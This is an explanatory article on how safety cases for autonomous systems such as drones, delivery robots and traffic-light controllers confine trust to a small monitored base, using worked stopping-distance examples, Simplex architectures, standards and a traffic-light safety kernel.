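# Trusted Bases in Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems

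## What a safety case is and what a trusted base is

A safety case, also known as an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and, more recently, autonomous systems, which are machines, such as driverless cars and drones, that choose their own actions. A safety case for an autonomous system often rests on a trusted base, the parts that a stated safety property depends on. Everything outside the base counts as untrusted, and the argument has to show that no untrusted component can cause the harm that the property rules out, however badly the component fails.

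### Claims, arguments and evidence

Until the mid-1970s, British workplace safety relied on specific rules that legislators had added over two centuries, mostly in response to events. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set a goal and left the means open, so operators needed a way to show that they had met it. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces the original concept of the safety case to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. Offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major accident hazards and that the risks to people are as low as is reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in the United Kingdom use safety cases today.

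A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define a claim as an assertion about a property of the system, evidence as factual material, and an argument as the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to support directly with evidence, so the safety case's author splits it into sub-claims until each can be supported by a measurement or a proof. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 requires the argument to be valid (if the premises are true, so is the conclusion) and also sound (the premises are true). For a machine that works outdoors, soundness is usually harder to establish than validity.

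Suppose the safety case for a drone that surveys a quarry beside a busy road claims that the drone never crosses the quarry's boundary. Three sub-claims support this: the drone's position is measured to within two metres (evidence: trials of the satellite receiver), a short program replaces any command that would take the drone over the boundary with a braking command (evidence: a proof about that program), and braking stops the drone in the distance available (evidence: flight tests at full load). The case also assumes that the wind stays below a stated speed, above which the operator undertakes not to fly. If a gust exceeds that speed, the argument is still valid but no longer sound. The case contains no claims about the software that decides where to fly next, so the argument doesn't depend on whether that software, which might be a neural network, is any good.

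### Why designers leave components out

Designers of autonomous systems like arguments of this kind partly because a learned component has no full specification. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control*, a proposal for driverless cars, that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down succinctly which output should follow from which input. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets a specification, so engineers cannot verify a network's output "there is a cyclist ahead" without a specification for it. Testing is not enough either, at least for rare and fatal failures. At the time, driverless fleets had driven far too few miles to show with statistical confidence that they matched a human driver's fatality rate, and any change to the code invalidates the earlier record.

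The older reason is cost. Jackson and colleagues report that NASA's flight software cost over $1,000 a line, against $10 to $50 for ordinary software, under a rigorous process that didn't include formal verification. The standard example of the effort formal verification takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls memory, the processor and devices for all the other programs). Jackson and colleagues put seL4 at about 10,000 lines of code, 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 8,700 lines of C, about 600 lines of assembly and about 20 person-years of proof effort. By either count of the code, each line took about 20 lines of proof. A driverless car runs far more code than seL4, so anyone who wanted a proof had to limit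 it to a very small part of the car.

These historical figures are out of date as of 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. The agents' subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including some rented servers. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker checks it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found eleven bugs in xv6 during the work.

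*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) holds that generative AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. In the xv6 result, for example, a person who relies on the main theorem can skip the proof, but has to accept some 4,600 lines of definitions that fix what the theorem means, plus a processor model of about 21,000 more lines. The theorem establishes that the kernel never produces a wrong output, but not that it produces any output at all. This limit matters for machines that move, because a program that brakes a car has to act in time.

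So verification effort is a weaker reason to keep the base small than it was, and designers can probably verify larger bases than they could in 2021. The difficulty of specification is still as strong a reason, because easier proofs don't help when nobody can state what a component should do.

### The trusted base in computer security

Jackson and colleagues define a trusted base as the portion of the code on which the critical safety properties depend, so that any part outside it can fail without compromising safety. In their example of encrypted messaging, if the programs that encrypt and decrypt at the two ends are correct, a network that lacks the keys cannot read messages or alter them undetected, even if it is faulty or hostile. The network can still lose messages, so what falls outside a trusted base depends on which property the argument is about.

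The idea of a trusted base developed in computer security. In the 1970s the US military wanted one computer to serve users with different clearances, and several groups built small security kernels to enforce the rules on who may read and write what. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the research contractor MITRE, used "trusted computing base" to mean all of an operating system's access-control mechanisms.

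The computer scientist John Rushby gave the classic statement of the benefit of such a kernel in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). He wrote that if its builders can prove the kernel secure, then "all non-kernel software becomes irrelevant to the security of the system". People rightly quote this as the original promise of the trusted base, but Rushby offered it as the motive for security kernels and immediately explained why the kernels of the day did not achieve this.

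His example was the program that queues files for a printer. It had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the kernel's rules stopped it from deleting less secret files after printing them, because a program must not alter anything at a lower classification than its own. Designers got round this by declaring the queueing program a "trusted process" and exempting it from the rule. Real systems had many such exemptions. Each one added a program that somebody had to verify along with the kernel, and Rushby complained that nobody had a precise account of what had to be proved about the combination. Similarly, if the boundary rule stops the quarry drone from landing at its own depot across the road, someone will write an exception, and the code that decides when the exception applies becomes part of the trusted base.

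The US Department of Defense made the term official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, first issued in 1983 and reissued in 1985. The Orange Book counted hardware and firmware as part of the base, as well as software. Under its definition, the base's ability to enforce a policy depends on correct mechanisms, the protection of those mechanisms, and correct input of the parameters the policy refers to. These parameters might be users' clearances, which an administrator types into an office computer, or the positions of other cars in the case of an autonomous car.

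Rushby's remedy was to take the security policy out of the kernel. He proposed a "separation kernel" that does nothing except make one processor behave like several isolated machines joined by a few fixed lines of communication. Small, specialised components on those simulated machines do the security work the system needs. Many current designs get their isolation from a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating systems that divides one machine among them. A car maker might run a large, untrusted operating system on one side of a hypervisor and a small trusted program on the other. The hypervisor is then part of the trusted base, because a fault in it could let one side overwrite the other.

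"Trusted" here means relied upon. "Trustworthy" means deserving of that reliance, and a part can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. In the xv6 project, for example, the proof relied on a published model of how the processor behaves. When part of the proof would not go through, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that the model was wrong. It allowed one processor core to bring back a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The boundary of a trusted base determines which parts people have to rely on. Showing that those parts deserve reliance takes separate evidence, so each part the designer moves out of the base is one less to find evidence for.

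### Monitors and the Simplex architecture

In an autonomous system, the trusted base usually includes a monitor, which checks proposed actions while the system runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The drone's boundary program is a monitor. According to Jackson and colleagues, it can serve as a trusted base if untrusted components cannot interfere with it and the property it checks is enough to ensure safety.

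The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in 2001 under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A later position paper by Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they can verify and a fast, complicated one that they cannot. They set a timer and let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface that allows it to move items but not to add, delete or change them. If it finishes in time and a quick check shows that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program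 does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a human being took the fast program's place.

In the sorting example, the answer is easy to check. With a moving machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the correct one. Simplex uses an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command has taken effect. The designer first defines a safe region, the set of states in which the harm does not occur. The designer then defines a smaller recovery region inside it, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system within the safe region. The complex controller stays in charge while the system is inside the recovery region, and the simple controller takes over at its edge.

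The drone needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed towards the boundary, *a* is the deceleration it can reliably achieve, and *t* is the delay before braking takes effect. At 10 metres a second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that comes to 2 + 10 = 12 metres. With the two metres of uncertainty about position, the handover has to happen no later than 14 metres from the line. Farther from the line than that, the route-finding software can do anything. The advantage is that nobody has to know how that software works, but somebody does have to know *a* and *t* for a heavy drone in bad conditions.

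Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise. The scheme also requires that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple part, that the simple part run on time, and that it work correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed possible.

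Simplex also assumes that the system's state is known. This is a fair assumption for the drone, because the boundary is a line on a map and a satellite receiver supplies the position. A car has to detect obstacles as it drives, generally with large neural networks. Jackson and colleagues observe that in a standard Simplex design, the software that turns raw sensor data into the controller's inputs is outside the safety controller but still part of the trusted base. The car's trusted base therefore generally includes learned components, which the designer hoped to leave out.

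People in the field draw different conclusions from this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and think it should shift back. Among those who look to the surrounding system for safety, some favour a safety kernel, a small piece of software that enforces safety rules whatever the rest of the software does. Others give the trusted part prioritised hardware access, so that it gets the processor, timers or devices ahead of untrusted parts whenever it needs them. In the certified control of Jackson and colleagues, the untrusted controller supplies signed sensor data as evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the trusted part only checks that evidence. Critics of all these approaches think no single base can support the safety argument. The disagreements are about whether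 isolation holds when trusted and untrusted parts share hardware, whether the base's rule and its fallback action (such as braking or hovering) prevent the harm, and what failure rate can justifiably be claimed.

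## How a safety case leaves a component out, step by step

A safety case has to justify leaving a component outside the trusted base, because drawing the boundary doesn't make that component harmless. Jackson and colleagues point out that the safety case must do this by showing that the base meets their two requirements, sufficiency and immunity from interference.

These requirements cover most of the argument, but some failures don't fit neatly under either. For example, untrusted software that can reach the motors through a second cable can bypass the monitor without interfering with it. Such gaps are easier to find if the argument has five conditions: complete mediation (every command to a device passes through the base), isolation (untrusted components cannot alter the base, delay it or starve it of resources), sufficiency (the property the base enforces is enough to prevent the harm),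 correctness of the base, and a safe fallback action.

### A delivery robot and its claims

Take a small delivery robot that travels along pavements at 2 metres a second. A learned planner chooses its path and speed. A monitor reads a range sensor, passes the planner's commands to the motors while the way ahead is clear, and brakes when the sensor shows an obstacle within 1.5 metres. The manufacturer wants the planner outside the base, so the safety case makes these claims:

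- The robot never drives into a stationary person or object in its path.
  - Complete mediation: every command to the motors and brakes passes through the monitor.
  - Isolation: the planner cannot alter the monitor, delay it, or take the processor time and memory that it needs.
  - Sufficiency: if the monitor responds to every obstacle at 1.5 metres, the robot stops before it reaches the obstacle.
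  - Correctness: the sensor detects every obstacle within 1.5 metres, and the monitor then always orders the brakes on.
  - Fallback action: the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second squared, and the robot is safe where it stops.

The top claim needs all five of these claims, and a proof of one can't make up for a gap in another. None of them is about whether the planner chooses good paths.

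The sufficiency claim uses the same arithmetic as the quarry drone's stopping distance. Braking takes 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. The robot covers another 0.4 metres during its reaction time, the 0.2 seconds from when the obstacle comes within range to when the brakes take hold. It needs 1.4 metres in total, so a detection range of 1.5 metres is enough.

Now suppose the planner and the monitor share a processor. On a crowded pavement the planner has more work to do, and the monitor finishes its check 0.1 seconds late. The robot travels another 0.2 metres before it brakes, so it needs 1.6 metres to stop and has only 1.5. It hits the obstacle at about 0.6 metres a second. The trusted code has no errors, and a proof that the monitor always gives the right answer would still be valid. The top claim is false because the isolation claim is false. The design had only 0.05 seconds to spare, and reading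 the monitor's code would not reveal that.

A claimed reaction time therefore needs its own evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists measured worst-case reaction and stopping times among the things a safety case should contain. The worst case matters because an average over a quiet afternoon would hide the 0.1 seconds. Measurement can also miss the worst case, which is one reason some designers prefer mechanisms that guarantee the monitor time on the processor.

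### Evidence for the five conditions

Testing gives little support to a claim of complete mediation. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026), which credits the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), explains why. If software can cause the harmful effect through an unobserved path, records of the normal path look the same whether or not anything has used the bypass. A year of clean logs from the robot's monitor is therefore no evidence that every command passes through it. The evidence has to come from the wiring, from the settings that determine which processor can write to which device, and from an inventory of service ports, remote-control links and update channels.

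A rule can create a bypass just as a physical connection can. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that waives the check when the untrusted part reports high confidence. Any faulty planner can report high confidence, so the waiver is as bad as connecting the planner directly to the motors.

Wan and colleagues also prove a formal version of the exclusion argument. In their model, a gate works out a set of safe actions at each step. If the planner's choice is in the set, the machine carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. An action counts as unsafe if it would cause the harm or leave the fallback unable to prevent it. Let *α*ₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set at step *t* contains any unsafe action. Let *η* be the risk that remains in the design-time argument, including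 the argument for the fallback. Then over *T* steps the probability of harm is at most

*α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*_T + *η*.

Nothing in this sum depends on the planner, provided that the planner cannot bypass the gate. The manufacturer can therefore retrain the planner or replace it, even with a hostile one, without repeating the safety argument. However, the model assumes that the gate produces its set before each decision. The delivery robot's late monitor breaks that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also covers only a single gate on a single path to the motors, and Wan and colleagues note that several gates on separate channels would need a new analysis.

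The definition of *α*ₜ refers to any unsafe action in the set, not just the one the planner proposes, because planners retry. Suppose a monitor tests proposals one at a time and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the planner makes ten proposals, all unsafe, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If it makes the same error on every proposal, retrying makes no difference. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since planners are normally run by generating many candidates and taking the first that passes. The delivery robot avoids the problem because its rule depends only on the distance ahead, whatever the planner proposes. A monitor that used a neural network to score each proposal would be vulnerable to it.

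Better programming can't remove every error either. Say the range sensor gives identical readings for open pavement and for a clean glass door. A monitor that lets the robot proceed on open pavement 99% of the time will also let it drive into the door 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues prove the general rule that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1,

where *α* is the probability of accepting an action in the situation where it is unsafe, *β* is the probability of rejecting the same action in the situation where it is safe, and *δ* measures how well the observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The manufacturer can fit a sensor that detects glass, keep the robot away from glass doors, or allow only actions that are safe in both situations. A cleverer monitor with the same readings won't help.

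Whether the monitor is sufficient depends heavily on the wording of the top claim, which for the delivery robot covers only stationary obstacles. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, including reaction time. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so a claim that the robot is always at rest before it meets a walking person would need a detection range of 3.2 metres. The monitor, though sufficient for stationary obstacles, falls far short of that range.

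An engineer can leave the planner out of a safety case only one hazard at a time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring this by the fraction of critical hazards that have a safety barrier independent of the learned part. Suppose a robot's critical hazards are hitting a stationary person, hitting a walking person, tipping off a kerb and blocking an ambulance. If only the first has such a barrier, the fraction is one quarter. The planner is still part of the argument for the other three hazards, and every update to it may call for new evidence. A list of the hazards without an independent barrier is probably more useful than the fraction, which gives a blocked ambulance and a fatal collision the same weight.

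The fallback action needs evidence from the real machine in bad conditions. On wet leaves, a robot that decelerates at 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2 needs 1.51 metres to stop, a centimetre more than the claim allows. Where it stops also matters, because a stationary robot that is harmless on a pavement is a hazard on a tram track.

### What joins the base unnoticed

The monitor may be only a few hundred lines of code, but the top claim also depends on parts that nobody thinks of as software the manufacturer has to trust. Some of these are obvious once someone asks. Jackson and colleagues' own design takes perception out of the trusted base but keeps the sensors and actuators in it. They also include the arbiter, which switches control from the main controller to the safety controller, because the safety controller can't intervene if the arbiter fails.

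The clock is easier to forget. The monitor uses it to work out how old a reading is, so if the clock runs slow or freezes, an old reading looks recent. A reading that is 0.1 seconds older than it appears uses up the same 0.2 metres as the late monitor did.

The power supply is another component that a safety case can leave out. When the motors draw a surge of current, the supply voltage can dip and reset the monitor's processor. This is dangerous if the brakes need power to close, because the robot will roll when the power fails. Spring-loaded brakes that need power to stay open will stop it. A shared power supply can also let one event disable both the planner and the monitor. *TIGARS*, a British and Japanese project on autonomous road vehicles, recommends that engineers not assume that failures are independent and that, where possible, they use experimental data to measure how strongly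 failures are correlated (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

When the evidence is a proof about source code, the compiler is part of the trusted base, because the proof applies to the robot only if the compiler translates the code faithfully. Standards address this dependency. For example, the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) includes requirements for confidence in software tools.

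When a hypervisor separates the planner from the monitor, the trusted base also includes the table that assigns memory and devices to each of them. One wrong line in that table can give the planner access to the monitor's memory, even if the hypervisor works exactly as its designers verified.

Other configuration errors can do just as much damage. If a technician fits wheels with a diameter 5% larger than the one in the settings file, the robot travels at 2.1 metres a second while reporting 2.0. It then needs 0.42 metres to react and 1.10 metres to brake, and the total of 1.52 metres is more than the distance available. The safety argument therefore also depends on everyone who can edit the settings file.

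Engineers sometimes add to the trusted base by accident when they try to save effort. Ordinary code usually checks and rescales an image before a neural network receives it, and engineers may be tempted to give the monitor the same processed image. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that the shared code then needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. They also note that the team that developed the learned part, working to a lower standard of rigour, may set the conditions under which the monitor should take over. The base then depends on that team's judgement, which was made without considering the base.

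### How published guidance writes the argument

The safety consultancy Adelard has published a template for a safety case with a monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with a sensor that has a learned component. The top claim is supported by three sub-claims: the sensor has the property that the system needs, guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and a recovery action brings it back. A further claim justifies inferring the top claim from these three. The template's creators consider its structure unremarkable, and the difficult reasoning is in this further claim. Most of the argument that the guard is separate from the sensor is made there and in the claim about recovery.

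The template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the learned component. On a drone, this may be a simple photocell that detects poor light. A health guard looks for signs that the component is unreliable, such as an answer that changes when the image changes slightly. A behaviour guard checks that outputs stay within set limits. The delivery robot's monitor is closest to a behaviour guard, but it is more independent than most because it has its own sensor and doesn't need to check whether the planner is working.

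Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. One is that guards sometimes take too long to finish their checks, as happened with the delivery robot. They suggest making the guards simpler and raising an alert when the system has trouble meeting its deadlines. Simpler guards help when the guard itself is slow, but they would do little for the robot, whose monitor was late because of the planner's work. An alert would help only if it triggered the brakes in time. Another defeater is a guard that intervenes too readily and makes the wider system unsafe, for example by braking when there is nothing ahead.

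This template still includes a claim about the learned sensor, so it reduces the trust placed in the sensor but doesn't remove it. The aim is to show that deployment is safe "or at least that the overall level of safety is improved", which was sensible given the sensors of the time. One of the template's examples of a plausible claim was that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least a second.

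The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts with the claim that the whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It splits this into two claims, one about operation inside a defined operating context and one about operation outside it. For operation inside the context, the safety case identifies the hazardous scenarios and sets out a "safe operating concept", a specification that the system must satisfy to mitigate them. Engineers then break this specification down into safety requirements, level by level, as the design becomes more detailed. The current edition, version 1.1 of July 2026, mainly changes the verification stage.

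SACE includes a monitor several levels down, as an optional claim that runtime monitoring "helps ensure" that the safety requirements are met. This is much weaker than claiming that everything outside the monitor is irrelevant. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the components it monitors but allow it to use the same inputs, so a dirty lens could give both bad data. They think one of the biggest challenges is correctly defining the limits that the monitor should check.

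The most useful part of SACE for an exclusion argument may be its stage on hazardous failures. A design that satisfies every identified safety requirement may still be able to do something dangerous, so engineers have to analyse each level of the design for hazardous behaviour. For the delivery robot, engineers should notice at this stage that the service port connects directly to the motor controller.

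In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues place the SACE argument inside a larger one. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The next level is the argument about the system, and the level below that has separate arguments about each AI model. Their example of a monitor stops a drone's learned stabiliser from sending sudden large changes of direction to the propellers. They think a monitor may make the assurance requirements on the AI model "less onerous". They also warn that an image classifier is hard to assess while it runs, because the machine has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's.

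Wan and colleagues go much further, saying that a planner can be replaced with no new safety argument. The difference comes largely from the two sides' different assumptions. The theorem assumes a gate that can already determine which actions are safe. That is realistic for the delivery robot and its range sensor if the isolation claim holds. It is much less realistic for a car that can detect cyclists only through the network the argument is supposed to leave out, and the safety case for that car still needs a claim about the network.

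### How standards give credit

Standards for cars and aircraft let engineers develop some parts less rigorously when others protect against their failures. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers how to divide a requirement between parts, when parts with different levels can coexist, and how to analyse dependent failures. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains that failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together isn't the product of their separate probabilities.

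Parts with different levels can share a processor if the engineers show "freedom from interference". Otherwise, the engineers must develop every part to the strictest level among them. The 2011 edition defined freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. A failure is the end of an element's ability to perform a function as required, and a cascading failure is one that causes another element to fail.

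David Haworth, who develops operating-system kernels for cars, pointed out a problem with this wording in *A question about ISO26262* (2017). One element can cause another to fail while still performing its own function flawlessly, and the definition, taken literally, wouldn't count that as interference. He thought the drafters probably didn't intend this, and found the 2016 text not significantly different.

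The delivery robot shows that the point matters in practice. Its planner didn't malfunction. It found a good path, but the problem was harder and took more of the processor, and the robot hit somebody. An engineer could close the gap in the definition by formally requiring the planner to stay within a budget of processor time, so that exceeding it counts as a failure. But the safety case would then rely on the planner to keep to its budget, which is the kind of reliance the case was meant to avoid, so something in the trusted base has to enforce the budget.

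ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well those systems work when nothing is broken. If a robot needs a sensor range of 3.2 metres, a working sensor with a range of 1.5 metres has a performance problem, not a malfunction. Credit under ISO 26262 therefore mostly supports claims about isolation and correctness, and engineers have to argue sufficiency by other means.

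The 2018 edition is still the published one. ISO marked Part 9 for revision in July 2024, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026. A draft third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which covers software, is also under review.

Civil aviation uses development assurance levels, which run from A for the most critical functions to E for the least critical. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation for a complex function that a simple monitor can disconnect, in which the monitor is assigned level A and the function level C. This arrangement suits a function that is more dangerous when it produces wrong outputs than when it produces none. If the aircraft can't do without the function, the designers add a conventional backup, which also needs level A.

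Engineers can take the credit only once, so if they have used it for the aircraft's system as a whole, they can't claim it again for a unit inside that system. The monitor must correctly detect all failure conditions of the learned function under all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail. The learned function must still reach level C. Fenn and colleagues think isolation can, in principle, prevent the learned function from making the monitor fail. They find it unclear whether a learned function can reach level C or whether a monitor can detect all its failures.

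Detecting a component's failures is much easier in some systems than in others. The only planner failures that matter to the delivery robot's top claim are commands to drive toward a nearby obstacle, and the monitor catches these by measuring the distance to the obstacle. When a vision system misses another aircraft, there may be no simple measurement that would reveal the error.

The level C requirement departs further from the original idea of a trusted base. Rushby described the hope that software outside a proven kernel would become irrelevant to security, but even with a level A monitor, the aviation rules don't treat the software outside it as irrelevant. Fenn and colleagues based their account on the 2010 edition of the aviation guidance, ARP4754A, which revision B replaced in December 2023. At the time, they found no agreed way to show that a learned component had reached any given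 level. SAE and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards, are still developing a joint process standard for such components, according to *GURU* (2026), a November paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

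## The case for a small kernel that controls every device

Supporters of the safety kernel want a stronger exclusion argument than the aviation rules allow. If one small program controls every device and carries out only safe commands, nobody should need evidence about the rest of the software, at least for the hazards that the program covers. Security kernels were already designed to protect secrets this way. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could work for safety, and concluded that it could rigorously exclude certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it shouldn't.

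### Rushby's condition

The security kernel goes back to the Anderson panel of 1972, which wanted a single mechanism to mediate all access to data. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994) lists three requirements for such a mechanism, and they match the correctness, complete mediation and isolation conditions in the delivery robot's safety case. Designers of security kernels also assume that an adversary wrote all the other software to get past the kernel. An argument that holds under this assumption also covers bugs in a robot's planner, even though few people think the planner is malicious.

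Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's condition as a formula. Let *P* be a statement about the system that must always be true, such as "conflicting directions never have green at the same time". Let op be the set of all operations, inside or outside the kernel, and let op\* be the set of all sequences of those operations. The kernel enforces *P* if

for every *α* in op\*, *P*(*α*).

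Here *α* is a sequence of operations, not an error probability as in the formulas of Wan and colleagues. *P*(*α*) means *P* holds for that sequence. It could be an ordinary day's work, a million random calls or an attacker's best attempt. Since the condition covers all sequences, the safety case needs no estimate of how likely each one is.

The condition has two requirements. First, the kernel must control the variables in *P*, because otherwise it can't keep *P* true by itself. Second, no behaviour outside the kernel can make *P* false.

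The two requirements reduce a proof about infinitely many sequences to a short list of checks. The engineer shows that *P* is true when the system starts and that each kernel operation keeps it true. Operations outside the kernel can't write to the variables in *P*, so they can't change whether it is true. By induction, *P* holds after a sequence of any length. The amount of work depends on how many operations the kernel has, not on how much software is outside it. This is the best argument for a small kernel, even now that proofs take less effort.

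Some designs called safety kernels don't meet this condition. Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, distinguish Rushby's kernel from designs that offer safety services, which work only if the application uses them properly. Such a design might provide a routine that safely shuts down a magnet, but if the application can also write directly to the magnet's power supply, the safety case has to include a claim that it never does.

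### A kernel for a traffic light

Ammann chose traffic lights because everybody understands the rules, but real controllers are complicated. Their source code can exceed 10 megabytes. They take messages from road sensors, a network and a front panel, and emergency vehicles can demand right of way. Ammann cites an assessment of verification techniques in which most versions of a traffic-light controller had hidden safety-critical faults.

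The kernel holds the colour of each direction's light and the time at which it last changed. It also has a table of the pairs of directions that conflict. There are three modes: normal operation, automatic flashing, and start-up flashing, which is also the error mode. Ammann derived *P* from the 1992 US industry standard for traffic controllers, and it has four parts:

- *P*₁: in normal operation and automatic flashing, at least one of any two conflicting directions is red.
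- *P*₂: outside the start-up mode, a red light may change only after a clearance delay on the conflicting directions, which gives vehicles time to leave the junction.
- *P*₃: in normal operation, a yellow light stays yellow for at least the time set for that direction.
- *P*₄: after an error, the lights flash for a minimum period before the kernel clears the error.

Other software can change the lights only by calling one of seven operations, and the kernel checks a condition before it carries out each one.

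| Operation | Condition that the kernel checks |
|---|---|
| Turn a light green | Normal mode; the light is red; every conflicting light is red and has been for its clearance time |
| Turn a light yellow | Normal mode; the light is green |
| Turn a light red | Normal mode; the light has been yellow for its full set time |
| Begin automatic flashing | Normal mode; every light has been red for its clearance time |
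| Begin normal operation (all lights go red) | Automatic flashing, or start-up flashing with no error outstanding |
| Register an error (start-up flashing begins) | None |
| Clear an error | The minimum flashing period has passed |

To check *P*₁, the engineer goes through the table. Turning a light green is safe because every conflicting light is already red. Turning it yellow is safe because the conflicting lights stay red, as they were while it was green. Turning a light red can't violate *P*₁. Automatic flashing uses a fixed pattern with a red light in every conflicting pair, and normal operation begins with every light red. The two error operations happen during start-up flashing, which *P*₁ doesn't cover.

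The other parts take less work. *P*₂ holds because only two operations can change a red light while it applies, turning it green and beginning automatic flashing, and both check the clearance time. *P*₃ holds because only turning a light red can end a yellow in normal operation, and that operation checks the yellow time. *P*₄ holds because only clearing an error can end the error state.

Suppose the north–south light is green. If other software requests green for east–west, the kernel rejects the request. The software must first turn the north–south light yellow, wait out the 4-second yellow time, turn the light red and wait out the 2-second clearance time. Requests sent in any other order, however many there are, will not make the lights change unsafely.

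The proofs are informal sketches, but the formal work still revealed a missing requirement that the conflict table never list a direction as conflicting with itself. Otherwise, *P*₁ would require that direction's light to be red forever. Ammann also notes that the proofs rely on the kernel recording the time whenever a light changes. Beginning automatic flashing changes some lights without updating the recorded times. This is harmless because the only ways out of automatic flashing are an error or a fresh start with every light red and every time reset. But if a programmer later added a direct route from flashing to green, the kernel could accept an old time as evidence that the junction was clear.

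The proofs cover the specification but not the code. A compiler would immediately reject the Ada program that Ammann sketches because two type names are swapped, but some errors are harder to find. Rushby points out that the usual layered verification shows that the code does at least what the specification requires, but doesn't show that it does nothing more. A second routine that writes to the lamps, perhaps left over from factory testing, could pass that kind of verification and still break *P*₁. Rushby concludes that engineers have to verify properties like *P*₁ directly on the implementation.

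### What the traffic kernel leaves to others

Traffic engineers also set a minimum green time, from 1 to 255 seconds, so that a light doesn't turn yellow right after turning green. Ammann's first draft of the yellow operation checked this minimum, but the final version doesn't. A short green is annoying but isn't a safety failure, because drivers still get the full yellow and clearance times. The controller may even have to cut the green short when an ambulance approaches.

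If the minimum had stayed in the kernel, it would have needed an exception for ambulances. The code that recognises an ambulance would then have become part of the trusted base, much as the printer queue did in Rushby's account of security kernels. In general, a rule does not belong in the kernel if there are good reasons to break it.

Traffic lights already had something like a safety kernel in a separate box, called the malfunction management unit. It watches the controller's outputs and forces the lights to flash if it detects a dangerous condition. It requires at least 2.6 seconds between the end of one green and the start of the next at every junction, because a higher limit would cause needless delays at some of them. The junction in the example needs 6 seconds. If faulty software allows only 5, the external unit accepts it, but the kernel rejects it because it has the times that the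 traffic engineer set for each direction.

The kernel also acts before the unsafe output leaves the controller, so the controller can try to recover and drivers may notice nothing. Engineers can tell from the log that the software was at fault, whereas if the external unit acts after the lamps have changed, the cause could just as well have been a short circuit.

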